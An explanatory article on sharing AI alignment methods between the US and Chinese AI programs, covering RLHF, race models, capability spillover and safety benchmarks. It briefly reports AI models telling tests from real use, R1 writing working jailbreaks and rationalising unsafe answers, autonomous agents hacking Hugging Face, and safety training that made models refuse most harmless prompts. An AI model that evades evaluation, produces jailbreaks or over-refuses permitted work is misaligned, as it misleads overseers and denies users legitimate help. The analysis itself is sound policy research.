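# Sharing AI Alignment Techniques with Rival National AI Programs

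## What could be shared with a rival, and how it would travel

Sharing AI alignment techniques with a rival program means giving AI developers in a strategically competing state the means to make their systems safer. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, within limits they set. Safety methods more broadly include any technique for training, testing or monitoring a model so that it does less harm. The most important case at present is the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models. A good deal of sharing between them happens without a government decision, when researchers publish papers, institutes put testing software online, and companies release entire models for download. How much good sharing does, and how much else it gives away, depends on what is shared and what the recipient can do with it.

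### How developers make a model, and where safety work enters

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

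Developers first gather text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates. At this stage they can also filter out harmful material, including passages with dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) rates this filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release.

In the next step, pre-training, the developer runs the text through the network and adjusts the weights whenever its prediction is wrong, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of behaving. It can only predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, as an exam paper would.

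In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason in steps. This involves supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Most alignment work happens at this stage, and much of the recent growth in what models can do has come from it too. The same techniques often serve both alignment and capabilities, which causes many of the difficulties with sharing them.

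Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people finding it easier to compare two answers than to define a good one. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The developer usually fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near certainty. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point, because otherwise training tends to settle on strange, unhelpful answers that score well. The procedure does not determine what raters should prefer, so it can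 instil freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology equally well. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises this as a reason for caution.

Training on written principles replaces many of those human ratings with a text. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, for instance that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. The developer then has the model draft an answer, criticise it against one of the principles and rewrite it, and trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices serve the same purpose as the raters' choices in RLHF. This matters to a recipient abroad because human ratings are an expensive dataset, while a list of principles fits on a few pages and anyone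 can read or amend it. But the recipient needs a model that is already good enough to judge answers against the principles.

Before release, the developer builds the model into a product and adds safeguards. One common safeguard is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. After release, the company monitors how people use the product and fixes problems. Many companies have also published frameworks that commit them to stricter security and monitoring if tests show, for example, that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. These tests have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report. A company that shares a model's weights also shares the effects of data filtering and post-training,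 but not the rest of its safety work, such as guard classifiers and monitoring, which is separate from the weights.

### Five things that can cross a border

A published method is the easiest thing to send and requires the most from the recipient. A paper on RLHF describes a procedure but does not supply the raters, ratings, chips or model. To use it, the recipient must have a base model worth aligning, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The recipient also needs engineers who can fill in what the paper leaves out.

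Tools and datasets save the recipient some of that labour. A typical tool is an evaluation framework, software for running standard tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. The British AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) built one called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). An international network of safety institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* To use such a framework, a developer needs a model to test, the computing power to run it, and staff who can interpret the scores. A dataset of dangerous prompts or model answers must also suit the recipient's language, and the recipient needs a training process that can use it.

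Sharing a model's weights transfers far more. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, so the recipient can skip data collection, pre-training and the human ratings, but still needs the hardware. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights later that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At one byte per parameter, that makes 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in memory, so a user needs to own or rent a cluster of chips. The safety training is built into the weights, but the recipient can train it out fairly easily, and no one can recall a model after release.

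A model's outputs can reach a rival without the model itself. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The recipient needs a base model of its own, the means to fine-tune it, and access to the teacher, for which a paid account may be enough. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 using the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune its V3 model, not counting the cost of pre-training V3. Distillation does not require the sender's consent, and US agencies accuse Chinese companies of having used it on American models.

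The remaining route is through researchers themselves, who share what they know when they change jobs, visit laboratories or write papers together. Some of what makes a method work rarely gets into a paper, such as which settings fail, or how to instruct raters so that they agree with one another. Microsoft set up a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced the whole field, so the United States benefited as well as China. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Passing on know-how requires colleagues who can follow the explanation, a model on which to try the method, and two governments that allow the conversation.

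### Why share, and why hold back

An accident with an AI system can affect countries other than the one that built it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. They could as easily have hacked a company in another country. RAND lists worse possibilities, including a crisis that begins when an autonomous military system fails, and large accidents in AI systems that parts of the world economy depend on. The extreme case would be loss of control, in which operators can no longer correct or stop a system. If a rival's developers know how to prevent such failures, people in the country that shared the techniques are safer too.

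In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent by giving the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and early versions of the device were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Sharing AI alignment techniques without revealing anything sensitive is harder. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Anthropic and OpenAI, is optimistic that sharing much of the safety research "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". But it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and with post-training methods it is often hard to say what counts as sensitive.

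The main worry is that helping a rival with safety may also help it compete. RLHF makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train it to do so. Even a pure safety gain might backfire. American officials declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they feared that firmer control would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees the same danger in AI that becomes trustworthy enough for a rival's armed forces to adopt, but not enough to be safe in military use.

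RAND accepts much of the argument that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will discover most of these methods anyway, so secrecy only buys time. But it answers that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It therefore leans towards talks on risk management and incident reporting rather than technical work. Bucknall and colleagues think the risk varies by subject. They find joint work on verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and on shared protocols less hazardous than joint infrastructure or testing. The second view seems more useful, since "technical" covers everything from a list of principles to a set of weights, and sharing these gives away very different amounts.

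### The two programs in December 2026

How much a few months matter depends partly on the length of the leader's lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), takes each leading open-weight model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. By this count the gap widens by a day every day until the next release; Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The count also leaves out anything the companies have built but not released.

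Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months in data that run to the end of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). The gap also depends on the skill, and "three months behind" is a fair summary of general ability but not of hacking. When the American centre and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

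The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as strategic. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China in order to protect an American lead. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from a US commission on economic and security relations with China, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. The broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have focused on open models. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that might keep it from catching up. The two governments have still agreed to continue talking about AI safety.

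Chinese developers also do safety work. Seventeen of them made voluntary commitments in December 2024, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately limited the new version's capacity for cyberattacks. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a company's announcement is weak evidence of how well the limit works. Still, laboratories like Moonshot already have the base models, computing clusters and engineers needed to use a published method. Unlike a country without such laboratories, they can apply a method from the paper alone in their next round of post-training.

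## When giving a rival better safety methods lowers total risk

A laboratory that adopts a better safety method gets more safety from the same work. It can use the gain to make its models safer, or it can put less work into safety and build faster at the same risk as before. Sharing AI alignment techniques with a rival makes everyone safer only if enough of the gain goes into safety, and competition encourages the rival to use it for speed instead. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of races for dangerous technology. Most do not explicitly include the sharing of safety methods, but they help explain when a competitor would use the gain to build faster.

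### A worked example

Suppose a program's chance of causing a disaster is exp(−k·e), where e is its safety effort (say, the staff time and computing power it devotes to safety) and k is how much each unit of effort achieves. With no effort a disaster is certain, and each unit of effort cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Sharing better methods with a rival multiplies its k by a number g. If the rival then changes its effort to e′, its risk becomes exp(−g·k·e′), which is lower than before only if e′ is greater than e/g. With g = 2, the rival's risk falls only if it keeps more than half of its old effort.

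In an illustrative example, the rival starts with k·e = 1, which gives it a risk of 37 percent, and the sender starts with a risk of 10 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one program causes a disaster is 1 − 0.63 × 0.90, or 43 percent.

| Case | Rival's risk | Sender's risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 37% | 10% | 43% |
| Gift with g = 2, rival keeps its effort | 14% | 10% | 22% |
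| Gift with g = 2, rival halves its effort, sender loses part of its lead | 37% | 15% | 46% |

In the bottom row, the rival moves half of its safety staff and chips to building more capable models. This exactly cancels the safety benefit of the shared methods, and the sender responds to its smaller lead by taking more risk. The outcome is slightly worse than with no sharing.

A government deciding whether to share would have to estimate several things that the example assumes. One is adoption, because a method that nobody uses has g = 1. If the rival applies the method to only some of its models, so that g is in effect 1.2, the combined risk falls to 37 percent instead of 22. Another is how much effort is withdrawn. Once the sender's own risk has risen to 15 percent, the rival has to keep about 55 percent of its effort, not 50, for the combined risk to stay below 43 percent.

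Some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more capable, so sharing them shrinks the sender's lead. The rival's more capable model may then be harder to keep safe, which lowers k and offsets part of the safety benefit.

Sharing a safety method can also lead the rival to go ahead with projects only because they now look safe. Suppose the rival had shelved two systems as too dangerous. With the new method, each carries the same 14 percent risk as the main program, so the rival builds both. The combined risk is then 42 percent, almost what it was before the method was shared, even though each of the rival's projects is much safer than its old one.

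The assumption that the two programs fail independently is also doubtful, since programs that use the same method share its flaws. If each program's risk stays the same, a shared flaw tends to make their failures coincide, which lowers the chance of at least one disaster but raises the chance of two.

### How competition sets the level of effort

The example does not explain why a rival would cut its effort. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple explanation. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level,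 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. The risk would rise to 80 percent with five teams, or fall to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

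Armstrong and colleagues consider sharing only as a way to reduce enmity, listing "sharing technologies or discoveries" alongside building trust and merging projects. Sharing would then help because the rival would mind losing less, almost regardless of what was shared. Under the paper's equations, sharing could also reduce risk more directly, though the paper does not explore this. If a shared method halved how much safety slows both teams, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the risk in the two-team case would again fall from 50 percent to zero. This suggests that the best methods to share are those that barely slow development, because a racing team has little reason to drop them.

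A laboratory that explains its safety tests also reveals something about how capable its models are, which can change the race too. In the two-team case above, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows its own capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the analysis to two states that are building a powerful military technology. The states face the same choice between safety and performance, but a higher score now only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. In an indecisive race the weaker state may win by luck, while in a very decisive one a tiny lead is enough to win.

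Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners gives a state a greater advantage in them. Learning how capable the other side is can raise or lower the risk. States compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. In the main numerical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until the decisiveness parameter reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four.

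These results concern knowledge of capabilities, which sharing safety methods can reveal as a side effect, and not the methods themselves. Between the United States and China, this side effect may be small for models already on the market, because anyone can test them and Raschka's count of the gap in days is public. Detailed safety results for unreleased models would reveal more.

In the same paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. The AI race is probably like this, since a model that comes second can still attack a hospital's computers. This is a good reason to want the rival to have better safety methods, but also a reason to doubt that it will keep up its effort once it has them.

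### When safer systems get used more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the decision to deploy a technology before its builders fully understand it. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has some chance of moving up a level. Each state decides whether to deploy, and if so whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state better odds of winning, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the other state too. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, so waiting has some value. Losing is worse for a state when enmity is high, but never as bad as a disaster.

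Making the most powerful version safer helps if the states were going to deploy it anyway. But if the danger was holding them back, the improvement may tempt them to go ahead. In the paper's example with low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. Both can hold off as long as a full-strength deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, both deploy at full strength immediately. In this example, reducing that chance from 22 to 15 percent therefore raises the probability that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 16 percent, if the states start from the safest equilibrium. Even a reduction to just over 5 percent would leave the probability of disaster in the race higher than before.

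Bitter enemies are willing to deploy at higher risk, so a safety improvement is less likely to change what they do and more likely to reduce the total danger. This is awkward for policy because sharing is safest with the rivals a government would least like to help. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest working on a less powerful version of a technology, so that states will prefer it to the riskier one. Their main example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major powers had refrained from fielding partly because they feared terrible mistakes.

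In the model, the technology becomes safer for both states at once, but in practice the sender usually has the method already. The model also fits some uses of AI much better than others. Chinese and American companies release new chatbots and coding agents every few months, and few of these releases are likely to depend on one more alignment method, so for these products the improvement is mostly a gain. But a state might well adopt automated advice on nuclear strikes because a new method had made it look reliable. RAND's worry about AI in a rival's armed forces is of this kind.

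Competition can cancel part of a safety gain even where nobody was holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research, while a fixed share goes to safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger of every later model, so faster progress leaves less time to learn. In the base case, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from data.

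Making safety research twice as productive would cut the chance of catastrophe to 32 percent if the companies kept the same speed. In Gan's model they speed up instead, to the maximum of 95 percent of their computing power, and the chance is 44 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Most of the benefit remains because the companies are already racing when the improvement arrives, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* may have been holding back. Commercial AI in the United States and China looks more like Gan's race, which favours sharing there, although Gan does not model foreign rivals.

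### A rival that is behind

In these models, helping a rival become more capable does not always increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile state can be most reckless when it is behind but still able to deploy an effective system, because its best chance of winning is to gamble on one it does not understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human participants, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and also responded to their opponent's previous move.

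When enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, closing the gap instead makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating their result as advice to help a laggard catch up, and think that reducing enmity may work better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that subsidizing computing power for a developer that is much more careful than its competitors often makes a race safer, but that subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm.

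A leader can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries as long as the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. The idea comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though alliances and other pressures also discouraged the rest.

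Sharing knowledge has an advantage over paying the laggard to stay out of the race. A leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to fear the laggard, and the laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. When winning is worth a great deal, sharing works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. However, Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, and an alignment method has little bargaining value if its inventors have already published it.

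### What current proposals would share

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, emphasizes keeping a lead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the coalition would ideally grow to include the whole world. He does not say in the essay whether members should give safety methods to China. The race models offer some support for a very long lead, because a laggard with no hope of winning tends to stop taking risks. But most published comparisons put the American lead at months rather than years.

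Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that the United States can keep China from building very powerful AI, because they think export controls only delay it. They argue that Washington should compete while cooperating to prevent catastrophes. They also warn that Chinese leaders who see American AI as a threat to their rule may cut corners on safety. Enmity works in much the same way in the race models. Brundage and Werner favour sharing safety lessons "where appropriate", partly because a reputation for safety would help sell American products abroad. But they reject the simple rule of competing on all capabilities and sharing all safety work, because the two are too hard to separate.

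A Chinese proposal puts more weight on common procedures. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees room for agreement on how to evaluate models, what testing to expect before release and how to report incidents. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, also wants a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to exchange experience. The proposal does not cover whether either side should hand over its training methods. Xiao cites the Hugging Face incident as an example, which a model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain.

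In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*), Knight and Singer (2026) draw the most detailed line between what to share and what to keep. They propose that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and compare ways to run safe laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. Neither side would reveal the specific tactics that make a model misbehave. The countries would also discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, but not those that require access to its inner workings.

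This restriction would limit how much capability the rival gains, but applied strictly, it would also exclude much of post-training. That matters because China's leading models are open-weight, so other people can run their own copies. Knight and Singer themselves cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American systems. A better filter would protect DeepSeek's own service but not the copies run elsewhere. To make those safer, a sender would have to share methods that change the model itself.

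## Published safety methods that also make models more capable

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, a side effect called capability spillover. The size of this effect depends on the method, and researchers have debated it far more often than they have measured it.

### Where the extra capability comes from

A base model only continues text, so its output usually doesn't reflect all the knowledge it gained in training. Training it to follow instructions adds little knowledge but makes the existing knowledge usable. Any company selling an AI product would want that, regardless of its views on safety.

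RLHF also makes models more capable because raters compare whole answers. The answer they prefer is usually more accurate or clearer, as well as less harmful. The reward model learns to score these qualities together, so training improves the language model on all of them.

In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a comment from the time, notes that a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, and recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities. The comparison measured which answers people preferred, so it does not mean that the small model knew as much as the large one.

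Other safety methods do not improve performance in this way. A guard classifier leaves the main model unchanged. Filtering dangerous passages out of the training data removes knowledge. Training a model to refuse to help with crimes adds something few customers pay for, and poorly done training makes it refuse ordinary requests too.

### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF began as alignment research. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and developed it at OpenAI from 2017. At the time, most researchers he spoke to thought human ratings were too expensive to train AI with. He did not expect RLHF to solve alignment, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have bad consequences, and a model might behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm. But he thought these failures would be hard to study until someone had built the basic version. More ambitious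 proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery.

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its November 2022 launch. Christiano defended his research soon after in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a long argument followed in the comments.

One critic of Christiano argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano had said that others would have developed RLHF anyway. The critic replied that the only capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the people who had developed RLHF now worked.

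Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He also saw a downside to holding RLHF back, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have come more abruptly once they caught up.

The evidence on this point was thin. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers that reviewers rated highly and had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. Other commenters noted that the models' underlying training data might also differ, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF, and considered it commercially unviable, but nobody in the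 discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it.

Christiano and the critic ended up closer to agreement than they had started. The critic counted AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that without the release of ChatGPT very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as most AI investment because more of it went directly into building such systems. Another commenter argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, Christiano's work could not have helped safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot.

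That answer is reasonable, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits, and it matters more when a rival is involved. The dispute was about the speed of AI progress worldwide, but a government also cares about its lead. Publication can narrow that lead because the inventor already has the method, so the benefit goes to those who don't. A method that speeds up world progress by a week could speed up a lagging program by much more. It is too late to withhold RLHF, which Chinese laboratories have used for years, but the same question will arise with the next method that improves both safety and usefulness.

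### What Chinese developers borrowed

DeepSeek is unusually direct about borrowing a safety method. It used Anthropic's constitutional AI to train its V3 model on open-ended questions, whose answers a program cannot check, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek had V3 vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as the reward. Adding further principles steered the model in the direction they described.

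DeepSeek used Anthropic's procedure but does not say that it also used Anthropic's principles. It reports "notable alignment effects", but the evidence it cites is better performance in subjective evaluations. It does not measure safety or quantify how much the method contributed. It also presents the technique as a route to models that improve themselves. A laboratory can evidently adopt a safety method because it is useful and treat the safety part as optional.

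*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also reported some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek's V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), from three Chinese universities and the company RealAI, then tried to make smaller versions of R1 safer. They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model receives written safety policies and reasons about them before deciding whether to answer. When they gave R1 such policies, it sometimes reasoned that an unsafe request belonged in a more lenient category, and so justified answering it. They therefore simplified the method by picking prompts that any model should plainly refuse and telling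 R1 to refuse whenever it identified an obvious legal or ethical risk in its reasoning.

The group discarded answers that did not clearly refuse, which left 15,000 examples, 5,000 of them responses to jailbreaks. It used these to fine-tune five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. R1 had generated the examples, so they resembled the reasoning these models already produced. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect on capability to this resemblance, since earlier attempts with short, ready-made refusals had often damaged reasoning.

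The table gives the results before and after training. The refusal columns count only full refusals on XSTest, a set of unsafe and harmless prompts. The last column gives the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 86.3% → 86.4% |
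| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 93.7% → 94.9% |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 91.3% → 91.7% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 94.9% → 95.9% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 95.9% → 95.7% |

The largest model also became harder to jailbreak. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one automated attack and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. Mathematics scores barely changed and coding scores fell by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points at every model size, so the method did not make the models notably more capable on these tests.

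The method also made models refuse more harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 7-billion-parameter model that refused almost nine in ten of them. The increase was smaller in the larger models, but no company would want its best model to refuse a fifth of these prompts. As the race models suggest, a competitor is likely to drop a safety method that makes its product worse.

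RealSafe-R1 shows that Chinese researchers could adapt a published American method within months. They worked on DeepSeek's open weights, so the paper does not show that DeepSeek adopted the method.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

Zhang and colleagues compared the same models before and after safety training. Developers more often present a good safety benchmark score as progress in itself, although the score may only reflect a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

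The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. To calculate it, they put the results of 12 knowledge and reasoning tests on the same scale and found the weighted combination that varied most from model to model (the first principal component). For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100 percent, unrelated ones about zero, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

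Two common measures of alignment correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the alignment measures tracked capability about as closely as one capability test tracks another. They correlated almost as strongly with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues counted only correlations below 40 percent as low. Many benchmarks in other areas of safety also correlated highly with capability, and intuition was a poor guide to which ones would.

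Given these figures, a rising alignment score is weak evidence that a rival's models have become safer. The figures are less useful for judging whether sharing a particular method would make those models more capable, because the correlation is across different models. Companies that build the strongest models may also spend the most on safety, which would make capability and alignment scores rise together even if neither caused the other. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like the answers, which is only part of alignment. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a useless test would have one too.

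The correlation can also miss a real improvement. The same training made every distilled DeepSeek model refuse far more unsafe prompts. But the larger models tended to refuse fewer than the smaller ones, so ranking them by size would have suggested that safety and capability conflict. To find out what a method does, a developer has to test a model before and after applying it.

### Rating areas of cooperation

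Bucknall and colleagues consider the question from a government's perspective. They distinguish the risk that joint safety research advances the best AI anywhere from the risk that it helps a rival catch up. The RLHF dispute was about the first, but a state in the lead has more reason to fear the second. They also warn that the research could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in the power grid, or let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

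They rate four areas of work against each risk, on a scale that in practice runs from minimal to moderate.

| Area | Advances the best AI anywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
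| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Cooperating on verification is relatively low-risk because checking a claim about a system does not improve the system. The parties can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over other members' territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining risks are mostly that inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security, or that a partner builds in a means of faking compliance.

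Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about what to do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They mostly record what all sides already know, so a rival learns little from them. The main hazard is political, because states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

Researchers could use shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, for safety experiments or to build a more capable model. Joint use would make it easier for the partners to notice if someone were building one. Software for running tests is safer to share than a cluster because it need not reveal anything about national systems.

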